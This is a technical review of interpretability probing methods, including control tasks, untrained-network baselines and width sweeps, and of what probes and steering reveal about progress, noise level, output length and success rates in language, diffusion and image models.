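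This control suits targets that depend mainly on the word, such as how often it appeared in the training data. It is less relevant to the share of positions already filled in, because a probe can't memorise that word by word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapts the idea by giving each position in the chain its own random label, because its probe might use position as a shortcut.

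A high control score also depends on the hidden state, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the model for the label. The method's accuracy on random tags was 74.48%, only 19.80 points lower than on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on a control task. No model encodes the random tags, but a hidden state that makes words easy to identify also makes their tags easy to learn.

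Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers shows this effect. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, and that the probe there relies more on a word's identity than on a representation of its part of speech.

Neither control directly tests whether the probe does the calculation. A better test would use other targets that can be calculated from the same quantities but would be of no use to the model. If an MLP predicts the product of two encoded numbers with an R² of 0.95, the researcher could also train it to predict the first number times the square of the second, or an arbitrary smooth function of both. Similar scores on all of these targets would suggest that the probe does the calculation. If the MLP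 predicts only the product well, the model has probably computed it.

The untrained-network control keeps the probe and the real targets but gives the model random weights. It shows how much of the score the architecture and the input can supply without any learning. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's contextual layers with untrained ones, keeping its trained word embeddings:

| Network | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP accuracy | MLP selectivity |
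|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

An MLP probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from the untrained layers than from ELMo's second layer. The selectivity scores suggest that it predicts them by recognising words in the untrained network and by using something closer to grammar in ELMo. Without those scores, the accuracies would suggest that training taught the second layer nothing about parts of speech. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the MLP scored 92.5% on ELMo's first layer but only 86.5% on the untrained layers.

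A high score from an untrained network means that the trained model's score is not evidence of learning. It doesn't show that the trained model fails to compute the target. A low score rules out the input and architecture as a sufficient explanation for that probe, but the trained model may only have made the ingredients easier to find. (Linear probes need this control too, since wide random networks can make many quantities linearly decodable.)

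### Wider probes and the gap to linear ones

A width sweep trains probes of increasing size on the same hidden states. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, ran one on π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained a linear probe and MLPs with 32 to 1,024 hidden units to predict the fraction of the episode remaining, 1 − t/T at step t of T. They trained each probe on true labels and, separately, on shuffled ones. The performance gap between true and shuffled labels remained large even for the widest probes, and they take this as a sign that progress is a meaningful property of the layer.

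The gap between the probes' scores on real and shuffled labels shows that progress can be predicted from the hidden state, but not that the model, rather than the probe, computes it. The probes were tested on whole episodes kept out of training, where a probe of any width should fail on shuffled labels. The linear probe is better evidence. Its R² was 0.95 at the same layer, so a nonlinear calculation in the probe could add at most 0.05.

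Even this linear probe may not read progress on the task. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object, the probe's predictions barely changed. It apparently relies on the images, perhaps on where the robot's arm is.

As a further control, they trained a linear probe on the raw observations. On unfamiliar episodes, it had an average R² of −2,628, compared with 0.81 for the probe on the model's hidden states. They conclude that the model's processing makes progress decodable. But an R² that far below zero means the raw-input probe extrapolated extremely badly. A probe with a suitable penalty on its weights would have been a fairer comparison.

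The change in score on the true labels is the more useful result of a width sweep. If the score is already high for a linear probe and stays level as width increases, a larger probe has little to compute. In a classification example from *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, MLP probes beat linear ones at predicting which mathematical concept a question tests in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.007 to 0.032. A score that keeps rising with width is ambiguous, because the model may store the quantity in a nonlinear form or the probe may be computing it.

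Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) had to choose between these explanations in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. They trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers and write the answer's digits in reverse order, units first. They probed the hidden state at the equals sign for each digit of the answer. In models that write one digit at a time, linear probes recovered the units digit but did little better than chance on the tens and hundreds. In models that receive each number as a single token, an MLP probe with 64 hidden units did better than chance on those two digits in the second and third of the four layers, but not in the last.

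Baeumel and colleagues attribute this to the MLP partly solving the addition itself. That seems likely, since information about both numbers has to reach the equals sign and the model doesn't need the later digits yet. But the model could also have computed the digits briefly and then overwritten them. Testing the same MLP on the difference between the two tens digits, which the model never needs, would help distinguish these explanations.

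The same paper explains a similar gap in the opposite way. In models that write the whole answer as one token, the MLP found the units digit much more accurately than the linear probe, and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may store the digit nonlinearly. The two explanations are compatible because these models need every digit at once. However, the reason for preferring one explanation over the other comes from knowledge of the task, not from the probe scores.

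### Othello and the choice of target

A gap between linear and MLP probes can also depend on how the target is labeled. In the Othello model, the gap largely disappeared when the discs were labeled "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white.

The arithmetic is simple. For an occupied square, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let s be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. With +1 for black and −1 for white, the colour is

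colour = m × s = ReLU(m + s) + ReLU(−m − s) − 1

If m and s are independent and each sign is equally likely, no weighted sum of them predicts the colour at all, but an MLP with two hidden units can compute it exactly. A narrower probe, which Hewitt and Liang recommend, could memorise less but could still do this calculation.

Garg repeated the comparison and added a floor. In Othello, a move also flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The floor uses who last placed a disc on a square and how long ago, but ignores all flips:

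| Target | Floor | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The linear probe's accuracy of 0.74 for black and white is below the floor, so it is no evidence that the model tracks flips. A probe could score about 0.73 by recognising empty squares and guessing the colour of the rest, because a game starts with four discs and gains one per move, which leaves about 46% of squares empty on average. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" achieves 92% of the possible improvement over the floor. This is strong evidence that the effects of flips are linearly decodable, which the original choice of labels had hidden.

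Scalar targets can have the same problem. Suppose a hidden state linearly encodes a token's position t and the total length T of the answer. A linear probe can then predict the remaining length, T − t, perfectly. For the completed share, t/T, it would have to divide. If lengths are spread evenly between 100 and 1,000 tokens and the researcher takes one token from a random point in each answer, the best linear probe for the share has an R² of

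(mean of T)² / (mean of T²) = 0.82

An MLP probe could score close to 1 on progress by dividing one number by another, both of which the model represents linearly. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model represents progress itself nonlinearly.

Before calling a representation nonlinear, it is therefore worth trying linear probes on related targets, such as the logarithm, the difference or the two parts of a ratio, and choosing among them on validation data. A high linear score for one of these targets also changes what the researcher can claim. In the example, high scores for the two parts of the ratio would support the claim that the hidden state encodes position and total length, but not that the model has computed the share.

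## The denoising step in diffusion models

A probe might also read or compute the fraction of an answer that a diffusion language model has already filled in. This fraction comes from a simple count over the whole sequence, so predicting it from one token's hidden state tests whether information about the count has reached that token. A high score does not show how much the result depends on training.

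### How a masked diffusion model writes

The training procedure for a masked diffusion language model draws a noise level s at random between 0 and 1 for each text, then replaces each token with a mask token with probability s. The model then predicts the original token at every masked position.

The model starts with the prompt followed by L mask tokens. At each denoising step, it predicts a probability distribution for every masked position, and a sampling rule decides which positions to fill. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) describes the rule used by LLaDA, a large model of this kind. LLaDA samples a token for each masked position and uses the probability the model assigned to that token as the confidence score. It keeps the tokens with the highest confidence and leaves the other positions masked for a later step.

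The model receives no step number and retains no hidden states from earlier steps. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that standard sampling re-embeds the current sequence at every step and computes new hidden states from it. Any information about progress must therefore come from the tokens currently in the sequence.

Rulli and colleagues measure progress by the share of answer positions already filled in:

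τ = 1 − (number of masked positions) / L

If 32 of 128 positions are still masked, τ is 0.75. Runs can reach the same τ in different numbers of steps. A run that fills one position per step reaches τ = 0.5 after 64 steps, while a run that fills eight per step reaches it after 8. If the two half-finished answers are identical, their hidden states are too, so no probe could distinguish the runs.

The masked share 1 − τ serves as the noise level s. In training it averages s and, with L = 128 positions, usually stays close to it. The best possible R² for predicting s from the masked sequence is L/(L + 2), or 0.985 here, the same formula as for success rates estimated from n samples. Training places the masks at random, whereas during generation they remain where the model was least confident.

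The ceiling for τ itself is exactly 1 because the sequence determines τ. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) notes that this is specific to masking. When noising replaces tokens with other random tokens or adds Gaussian noise to an image, the noise level can't be read directly from the input.

An ideal model would not need to track τ. The masking does not depend on what the tokens are, so once the visible tokens are known, the noise level adds no information about the missing ones. τ might still be useful to a real network, for example as a rough guide to how confident its predictions should be.

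### The probe scores

Rulli and colleagues trained a separate MLP probe for each of the 32 layers of LLaDA-1.5 and the 28 layers of Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model. Each probe predicts τ from one token's hidden state. In LLaDA, R² was above 0.5 at every layer, and Dream's scores followed a similar pattern. Probes trained only on masked tokens did slightly better than those trained only on filled-in tokens.

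The paper is inconsistent about where LLaDA's score falls. According to the text, it drops slightly in both the earliest and the latest layers. According to the figure caption, it drops with depth until the error is almost half the variance of τ. A low score in the earliest layers would suggest that the model needs several layers to gather the count, whereas a high one would suggest that the first attention layers gather it at once.

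The paper uses 300 training examples and 100 validation examples, and mentions no separate test set. This is probably harmless because the probes all trained for a fixed 20 passes with the same settings and the paper shows results for every layer, which left little opportunity to pick a lucky result.

A bigger problem is that the paper reports no controls with shuffled labels or an untrained network, and no baseline from simple inputs. It does report linear probes with the same sigmoid output. These tracked τ well in the early and middle layers of both models, then got worse faster than the MLPs, and did no better than predicting the mean in the final layers. Linear probes trained only on filled-in tokens were noticeably worse than the others in LLaDA, but the choice of tokens hardly mattered in Dream.

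Rulli and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers still encode τ but in a less linear form. That is possible, but the MLP may instead be inferring τ from something else in those layers, most obviously the prediction the model is about to make. The missing tokens are easier to predict when more of the answer is visible, so a probe that detects how certain the prediction is could give a fair estimate of τ even if the model no longer encoded the count.

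### What one token gives away by itself

A probe can earn part of its score without any count, because masked tokens come mostly from early steps and filled-in tokens mostly from late ones. If tokens are filled in at a steady rate, the step, scaled from 0 to 1, has a variance of 1/18 within each type and 1/12 overall, so a probe that detects only whether a token is masked has an R² of 0.33.

Position can add to this, because the order of filling isn't random. Rulli and colleagues cite work showing that confidence-based samplers tend to fill both ends of an answer before the middle. In the extreme case, a token's position would determine exactly when it gets filled, at a time u on the same scale as τ. If the token is still masked, τ lies between 0 and u, and if it is filled in, τ lies between u and 1. The best guess for τ is the middle of that range. Averaged over all tokens, the remaining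 variance is 1/24, half of the total of 1/12.

| What the probe can tell about its token | R² on all tokens | R² on one type only |
|---|---|---|
| Masked or filled in | 0.33 | 0 |
| Type and exact place in the filling order | 0.50 | 0.25 |

These are upper limits on what a token's own history can explain, since real filling orders vary with the text. For a probe trained on all tokens, an R² just above 0.5 in the deepest layers is barely more than type and position could provide. The probes restricted to one type are much better evidence. Among masked tokens alone, type is useless and position gives at most 0.25, so a probe that scores above 0.5 must use information from other tokens, and it explains at least a third of the variance that position leaves unexplained.

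Rulli and colleagues use the restriction to find out which tokens carry the signal, but it also works as a partial control. It doesn't rule out that the probe relies on the certainty of the prediction, which also depends on the other tokens. To test that, a researcher could use the entropy of the model's output at the same position as a baseline, or compare prompts that nearly determine the answer, such as a request to repeat a sentence, with open-ended ones at the same τ. A probe that relies on certainty should guess too high on the prompts that nearly determine the answer.

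### How the count could reach a single token

This is clearest in much smaller models. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained masked diffusion transformers with two or three attention layers and no MLPs. In six of these models, they fitted a linear probe to predict the share of masked tokens from the representation at a single position. R² was about 0 at the input embeddings, as expected, because every mask token has the same embedding regardless of how many others there are. After the first attention layer, R² was between 0.82 and 0.91 at both masked and visible positions.

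A linear probe with that score leaves the probe little to compute, so the share is clearly present in a simple form. Whether the model learned to put it there is less clear. Consider an attention head that spreads its attention evenly over P prompt tokens and L answer tokens. Its output is the average of one vector per token. All mask tokens contribute the same vector, and its weight in the average is

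(1 − τ) × L / (P + L)

With no prompt, this is exactly the masked share. A network can produce it without training, because attention with small random weights is close to even and a linear probe can learn the direction of the mask vector. An untrained copy of these small models might well come close to 0.9, but Catruna and Radoi don't report that control.

In a large model with a prompt, even attention isn't enough to determine τ. For a 100-token answer, the mask vector has a weight of 0.125 both when half the answer is masked and the prompt has 300 tokens (τ = 0.5) and when a quarter is masked and the prompt has 100 tokens (τ = 0.75). To distinguish these cases, the hidden state must also contain information about the lengths of the prompt and answer. An untrained-network control for LLaDA would therefore be most informative on data where both lengths vary widely. If the trained model's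 advantage appeared mainly there, it would be good evidence that training taught it to relate the number of masks to the length of the answer.

Catruna and Radoi also tested whether their models use the mask share. They kept the text around a masked position fixed and masked more tokens far away, which raised the entropy of the prediction by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. The extra masks also hide text that might have helped, so this increase alone proves little. They therefore took the component of the hidden state along the mask-share direction from a heavily masked run and patched it into the same position in a lightly masked run, after the first attention layer. This closed 13% to 88% of the entropy gap, about 40% on average, while a random direction of equal size had little effect. They expected only a partial shift because later attention layers can recover the true share from the other positions.

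### Averages over a hundred stages of progress

To find a direction for steering the large models, Rulli and colleagues divided progress into 100 bins and, for each layer, averaged the hidden states of all answer tokens in each bin. When they fed these mean vectors to the trained probes, the output rose steadily with the bin number (correlation 0.976 for LLaDA and 0.962 for Dream). They take this as confirmation that the mean vectors and the probes capture the same signal.

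Averaging can create the statistic it is supposed to reveal, though, and here it almost certainly contributes. At progress τ, a share τ of the answer tokens are filled in, so the mean vector is

μ(τ) = (1 − τ) × m + τ × f

where m is the average hidden state of the masked tokens and f that of the filled-in ones. Even if neither depended on τ, the mean vectors would move along a straight line from m to f as the answer filled in. A probe that could only recognise a token's type would then probably give a high correlation too.

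The shape of the real curve fits this account quite well. In most layers, a single direction explains over 90% of the variance among the mean vectors, and in two dimensions the vectors trace a parabola. If m and f each shift steadily with τ, the formula above becomes quadratic and produces such a curve. The bend suggests that the states of masked or filled-in tokens themselves change with progress. Averaging the two types separately would show this directly.

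The averages also vary more across layers than the shared parabola suggests. In LLaDA, the mean vectors for the same bin point in similar directions at most layers, but the last layer's are nearly at right angles to the rest. Dream's layers fall into three blocks (1 to 6, 7 to 20 and 21 to 27) with weak agreement between them, so a linear probe fitted in one block probably wouldn't work in another.

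### Steering towards an earlier or later stage

During generation, Rulli and colleagues replaced the mean vector of the current stage t with that of a target stage t̂, at every token of one layer:

new hidden state = h − μ(t) + μ(t̂)

The effects were strongest near the end of the network, at layer 29 of LLaDA and layer 25 of Dream. Steering towards a later stage made the predictions more confident and lowered their entropy, while steering towards an earlier stage did the opposite. The change in the output distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the two stages. The pattern was the same for answers of 64 and 128 tokens.

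As a control, they drew a random vector with the same covariance as the hidden states, scaled it to the length of the steering vector and added it to every token. This produced no consistent trend in confidence or entropy, but the KL divergence was about half as large as with the steering vector. A good part of the divergence therefore comes from the length of the added vector, so the direction of the change in entropy is better evidence than the KL divergence.

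A second control split the steering vector into a part in the plane that captures most of the variation among the mean vectors and a part perpendicular to that plane. When both were scaled to full length, the part in the plane reproduced the original effect, while the perpendicular part had no coherent effect.

These controls show that the direction matters, but not that it represents progress. As explained above, the vector from an early to a late stage also points from "masked" to "filled in". Moving a masked token's state along this vector makes it more like the state of a filled-in token, which could raise the model's confidence even if the model doesn't represent how far along the answer is. The small models are a cleaner test in this respect, because the patched position was masked in both runs.

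Steering in the early layers had no more effect than a random push. To see why, Rulli and colleagues steered at layer 6 and followed the probes' estimates of τ through the later layers. The steered and unsteered estimates converged and were almost the same by the final blocks. The probes could account for part of this. A well-calibrated probe's prediction moves on average by R² times the change in the true τ, so a probe with an R² of 0.5 would show only half of any shift, but that isn't enough to make the shift disappear. More likely, the later layers recompute τ, since attention can still read the mask tokens in the sequence.

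Late in the process, the model removed the shift within a few layers. But when the answer had barely begun and the target was the last stage, the shift persisted to layer 31.

The benchmark scores show how much the steering damaged the answers. HumanEval tests programming and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Scores are percentages, with steering at layer 29 for LLaDA and layer 25 for Dream:

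| Model and benchmark | Unsteered | To stage 1 | To stage 50 | To stage 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 84.3 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 44.5 | 41.6 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| LLaDA, StrategyQA | 69.5 | 63.1 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 68.8 | 51.6 | 59.5 | 23.1 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 35.0 | 28.0 | 35.0 | 23.8 |
| Dream, StrategyQA | 68.3 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 68.3 |

Pushing LLaDA's late layers to "finished" from the start only slightly reduces its accuracy on maths problems. The signal may have some role in those layers, but its accuracy doesn't seem essential to the answer.

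Rulli and colleagues read Dream's wrong answers on GSM8K and traced the collapse to an end-of-sequence token that the model often placed near the beginning. These models learn to follow one such token with more, so the rest of the answer was empty. They conclude that the signal is mixed up with which tokens are likely at each stage, and so isn't a neutral progress counter. The averaging may be partly responsible. Finished answers that are shorter than the available space end in a long run of end-of-sequence tokens, whose hidden states go into the mean vector for stage 100. Steering towards that vector could then add "end of sequence" directly to every position.

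### Noise levels in images

Image diffusion models start from Gaussian noise and remove it gradually. Most of them receive the noise level as an extra input, because Gaussian noise has no discrete units they could count to work it out. In *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed this input from a range of models. Most then produced only slightly worse images, some produced better ones, and one variant failed completely.

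The explanation is that a noisy image reveals how noisy it is. Let the input be z = (1 − t)x + tε, where x is the clean image, ε is standard Gaussian noise and t is the noise level. For the simplified case of a single known image with d values, Sun and colleagues derive

Var(t | z) ≈ t² / (2d)

If t is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of t² is 1/3, so the remaining variance is about 1/(6d). Dividing this by the total variance of 1/12 gives about 2/d, so the ceiling on R² is roughly 1 − 2/d. For a 32 × 32 colour image, d = 3,072 and the ceiling is 0.9993.

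With many possible images, one way to estimate the noise level is from the overall size of the input. Chávez (2026), in *On the Asymptotic Redundancy of Timestep Conditioning in Diffusion Models*, uses a common variant in which the clean image has weight √a and the noise has weight √(1 − a). Suppose the average squared value of a clean image is C. The average squared value of the noisy image then approaches

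1 + a(C − 1)

as d grows, and solving for a gives the noise level. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, C is about 0.256. An average squared value of 0.628 therefore implies a = 0.5. With 3,072 values, the randomness of the noise makes this estimate uncertain by about 0.02.

The proof requires the average squared pixel value, C, to be nearly the same for every clean image. C must also differ from 1, because otherwise the size of the input would be the same at every noise level. Chávez points out that natural images may break the first condition, because brightness and contrast affect all pixels together. An image with a C of 0.35 instead of 0.256 would give an estimate of 0.44 for a when the true value is 0.5.

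Under these conditions, as d grows, the best predictor without the timestep becomes as accurate as the best one with it, measured by mean squared error per value. The paper's experiments don't settle whether this holds for real networks. Models without the timestep did about as well or better in three of four comparisons, but all of them were undertrained, and Chávez calls the results inconclusive.

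*Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (Kadkhodaie, Pooladian et al., 2026) replaces the condition on brightness with one on structure. If clean images vary in only a few directions, everything in the remaining directions is noise, so the noise level can be estimated from its size. In an example with data that vary in two directions, estimates of the noise level were widely scattered and generation failed in a two-dimensional space, but generation worked in a space of 500 dimensions.

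### A probe with an untrained control

We should therefore expect a probe to find the noise level in an image model easily, and much of its accuracy to come from information already in the input. *Mean Mode Screaming* (Lu, 2026) confirms both. Lu probed a 400-layer transformer that generates images from captions and never receives the timestep, t. Image and caption tokens share one sequence. At each layer probed, Lu averaged the hidden states of the image tokens and used ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, to predict t. R² was nearly perfect at all of these layers.

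Lu kept all noisy versions of an image on the same side of the split and ran three controls: shuffled labels, an untrained network and a baseline of simple input statistics. The untrained network also gave substantial scores in its early image tokens. Without this control, the near-perfect R² would have looked like something the model had learned. Adding the hidden states to the simple statistics removed nearly all of the error those statistics had left, so the trained model does supply more than they do. (The probe reads an average over all image tokens, so its score can't be credited to any single one.)

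The caption tokens are more revealing because their embeddings come from clean text and contain no information about the noise. Any information about the noise that a probe finds there must therefore have arrived through attention. In the trained network, a probe could predict t well from the average caption state after a few layers. Lu concludes that training makes the network preserve the signal across its layers and carry it over to the text.

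How much this comparison proves depends on how the untrained network was initialized. The trained model's attention output weights started at zero. An untrained control with the same starting weights couldn't pass any information from image to caption, so it would necessarily score zero. A control with random output weights would be fairer.

Masked text is probably more like the image tokens than the caption tokens. The mask tokens make τ easy to extract, and even an attention layer with random weights spreads some of that information to every position. No one can tell how much of the R² above 0.5 comes from training until someone runs LLaDA or Dream with random weights.

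The question would be easier to settle in a model that doesn't use masks. DiffusionGemma, which Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, starts from random tokens and replaces low-confidence ones with new random tokens after each step. It has no masks to count, so τ as defined above doesn't exist, but a probe could instead predict the share of tokens that are still random. The probe could partly estimate this share from word frequencies, since random draws from the vocabulary are mostly rare tokens. Doing better requires recognising which words fit together, which an untrained network can't do. But DiffusionGemma also passes one vector per position from each step to the next, summarising its last predictions. These vectors are all zero before the first step and later reflect how certain the predictions have become, so a fair baseline would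 have to include them.

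## Output length and chance of success

The share of masked tokens depends only on a diffusion model's current sequence, whereas an answer's length and correctness also depend on tokens the model has not yet generated. When the model samples those tokens at random, a probe can at best predict an average over the possible continuations.

### What sampling leaves open

Suppose a model answers every question in either 100 or 300 tokens, with equal probability. At the end of the prompt, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 200 tokens, which is always off by 100. If the first token of the answer reveals which length it will be, a probe on the hidden state at that token can predict the length exactly. The maximum R² for total length rises from 0 to 1 in one token, only because the random choice has been made.

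How much of the outcome the prompt determines depends on how the researcher generates the labels. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely token, the prompt fixes the whole answer, so the highest possible probe score is 1. A probe on the hidden state is unlikely to get near that score, because in general the only way to find out how a long answer ends is to generate it. Under random sampling, the length of a single answer is partly random. The average length over many samples is again fixed by the prompt, and estimating it from a finite number of samples only adds label noise.

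### Predicting length from the prompt

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained MLP probes with one hidden layer to predict six attributes of a model's coming answer from the prompt's hidden states. They tested eight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and took the labels from greedily decoded answers. Two of the attributes are numbers (the answer's length in tokens and the number of steps in a maths solution), and the other four are categories, such as which animal a story will introduce.

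Predicted and actual lengths correlated strongly in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and more weakly but still positively in base models. Probes trained on one dataset made less accurate predictions on another, but those predictions still correlated clearly with the actual lengths.

Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan part of their answers as soon as they have read the prompt. For length, a simpler explanation is that the hidden state encodes the kind of request. Essay requests lead to longer answers than requests for definitions, and a probe can learn the typical length for each. The probes did poorly on early layers, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign of learned computation rather than simple correlation. But the simpler explanation also fits this result, because information about the request takes several layers to reach the last prompt token. Ustaomeroglu and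 colleagues warn that a high-capacity probe can learn to predict later text from the text so far through a mapping that the model itself doesn't implement.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers before giving them. These estimates barely correlated with the real lengths, and the probes did far better. They infer that the models encode more about their answers than they can report. But the comparison favours the probes, which learned from labelled examples while the fine-tuned models had none.

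As the probe widened, scores for length and number of steps levelled off at around 16 hidden units, and no attribute gained from more than 128. A probe with one hidden unit projects the hidden state onto a single direction and clips one end of the range, so it ranks answers almost as a linear probe would. The gain from 1 to 16 units could mean that length is stored nonlinearly, or that very narrow MLPs are hard to train. A linear probe trained on the same data would help distinguish these explanations.

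*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used the hidden state at an answer's first token to forecast the answer's length, and the hidden state at its last token to measure it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score at the first token was negligible in the shallow layers and rose sharply around layer 10. At the last token, the score was already high at layer 2 because the whole answer was available to count. The paper calls the first result planning. However, its models learn from prompts that request a specific number of words, and on such prompts a probe could succeed by finding the requested number.

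### How much of the error is luck

Merzouk and colleagues sampled answers at random and measured how much of the length the prompt leaves open. They trained a linear probe on the last prompt token to predict total length. For Llama-3.1-8B on the school maths problems of GSM8K, the results were:

| Predictor | Mean absolute error (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Constant median | 58.7 |
| Prompt length | 52.4 |
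| Word frequencies in the prompt | 52.0 |
| Prompt length and word frequencies | 50.5 |
| Linear probe | 42.3 |
| Resampling spread | 34.8 |

For the last row, they drew ten new answers to each test prompt and compared the length of each with the median length of the other nine. This slightly overstates the lowest possible error, because the median of nine answers is noisy. Using the median of all ten gives 30.0, which is too low because that median includes the answer being scored.

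The probe's error looks fairly good compared with this limit, though mediocre compared with zero. The probe closes 69% of the gap between the constant median's error and the limit of 34.8. If the baseline is the surface features' error instead, it closes 52% of the gap, or 40% if the limit is 30.0. The surface features account for half of the probe's improvement over the median, and a stronger text-based predictor might account for more.

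The probe beat the constant median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On the five natural-language datasets, its error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the median's. These figures cover only answers that finished within 1,024 tokens, which narrows the range of the target. With Llama, this limit excluded about 15% of the answers to competition maths problems (MATH) and about a third of those in OpenThoughts, a set of long reasoning problems.

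### Counting down during the answer

A second probe predicts the remaining length at every token. A simple rival is to take the first probe's estimate at the end of the prompt and subtract one for each token written. If the second probe does better, later hidden states have added something. The mean absolute errors for Llama were:

| Dataset | Constant median | Countdown | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
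| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |

Across all three models, the probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of the 20 combinations and lost by more than one token in five. A loss doesn't prove that the later hidden states add nothing, because the countdown receives the exact position and the probe has to infer it. Conditional probing, with the countdown as an extra input, would be a better test.

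Merzouk and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels for GSM8K. Shuffling across answers gave an error of 66.5 and shuffling within each answer gave 67.6, compared with 34.5 for the real probe in the same run. The within-answer control learns to predict the average remaining length of each answer, which is about half its total length. They infer that the real probe does better because it tracks position, not because it predicts how long the answer will be.

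Reaching an error of 34.5 probably requires knowing both the position and the length. The countdown had an error of 42.3 at the end of the prompt and 44.0 per token. A countdown from the median length has an error of 58.7 at the end of the prompt, so its error per token would be about 60. Knowing only the position is therefore not much better than knowing only the length, and neither gets close to 34.5.

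### Uneven transfer between datasets

Probes trained on natural-language datasets predicted output length on another dataset better than a constant guess of that dataset's median in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on two synthetic tasks did so in only 2 of 28 cases, and never on natural language. This is a strict test because the median comes from the new dataset, whose typical lengths the probe has never seen. A probe that ranked the new answers perfectly by length but overestimated every length by 100 tokens could still fail.

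The synthetic tasks ask the model to count up to a number n or down from it. Llama uses about two tokens per number, so when it has written "40" while counting down, about 80 tokens remain. The probe can get the remaining length directly from the last number, which requires no foresight. This would explain why its error was only 4.4 tokens on counting down. On counting up, the numbers grow as the remaining length shrinks, which would explain why the same probe had an error of 184 tokens, compared with 118 for always guessing the median. Merzouk and colleagues suggest more generally that synthetic data let a probe rely on any direction that happens to track the number in the prompt.

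### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" before they go back over a step. This happened 55 times in 1,287 answers by Qwen3-4B to GSM8K problems, and the predicted remaining length rose by an average of 72.8 tokens when it did. At comparable positions in other answers, the prediction fell by an average of 0.7 tokens. Of 7,938 different tokens, "Wait" had the largest average effect.

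A good forecast can jump like this without any change of plan. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of writing "Wait", which would lead to 200 more tokens on average, and would otherwise need 20. The best forecast before that token is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 20 = 38. If the model writes "Wait", the forecast jumps to 200. Averaged over all the tokens the model might write, an ideal forecast falls by exactly one per token. The probe's average change was close to that, at −0.93.

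The probe could also have a fixed weight for "Wait", as Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge. Its input includes the embedding layer, so it can recognise the token without using anything the model has computed about the problem. Inserting "Wait" into solutions that need no correction would help to separate the two explanations. If the estimate rose just as much in those solutions, the probe would be responding to the word itself.

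They also steered Llama by adding the probe's direction to layer 24 at every position. Over the range they selected, the average GSM8K answer went from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. The effect was erratic at layers 8 and 16. They chose the layer and range after seeing the results, and they did not try random directions of the same size, so other directions might change the length too.

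### Does length need an MLP?

Earlier work had predicted remaining length with nonlinear probes, such as the MLP and graph network used by Grzegorz Piotrowski and colleagues (2025). The linear result shows that length can be decoded from these models without an MLP. An MLP might still predict length better, but Merzouk and colleagues did not train one on the same data.

A linear probe can subtract the position from the total length and add up many weak cues, so their claim that it cannot compute its target from weak features is too strong. Their probe also reads the hidden states of all layers together, which for Llama makes 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 inputs. In Qwen3-4B, this joint probe did better than a probe on any single layer, and the single-layer probes improved mainly through the middle third of the network.

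These concerns don't matter if the aim is only a good prediction. *Predict, Don't Iterate* (2026) uses a three-layer MLP to predict how much space a diffusion language model should leave when it fills a gap in a text. The probe predicts the logarithm of this length from the hidden state of a mask token and separate averages over the last four tokens before the gap and the first four after it.

### The chance of success

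Like the average length, the share of correct answers over many samples is a fixed property of the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* estimated this share for competition maths questions and predicted it from hidden states at the end of the prompt. The table gives rank correlations with the estimated success rates:

| Model | Linear probe | MLP probe (256 units) | Word frequencies | Question length |
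|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

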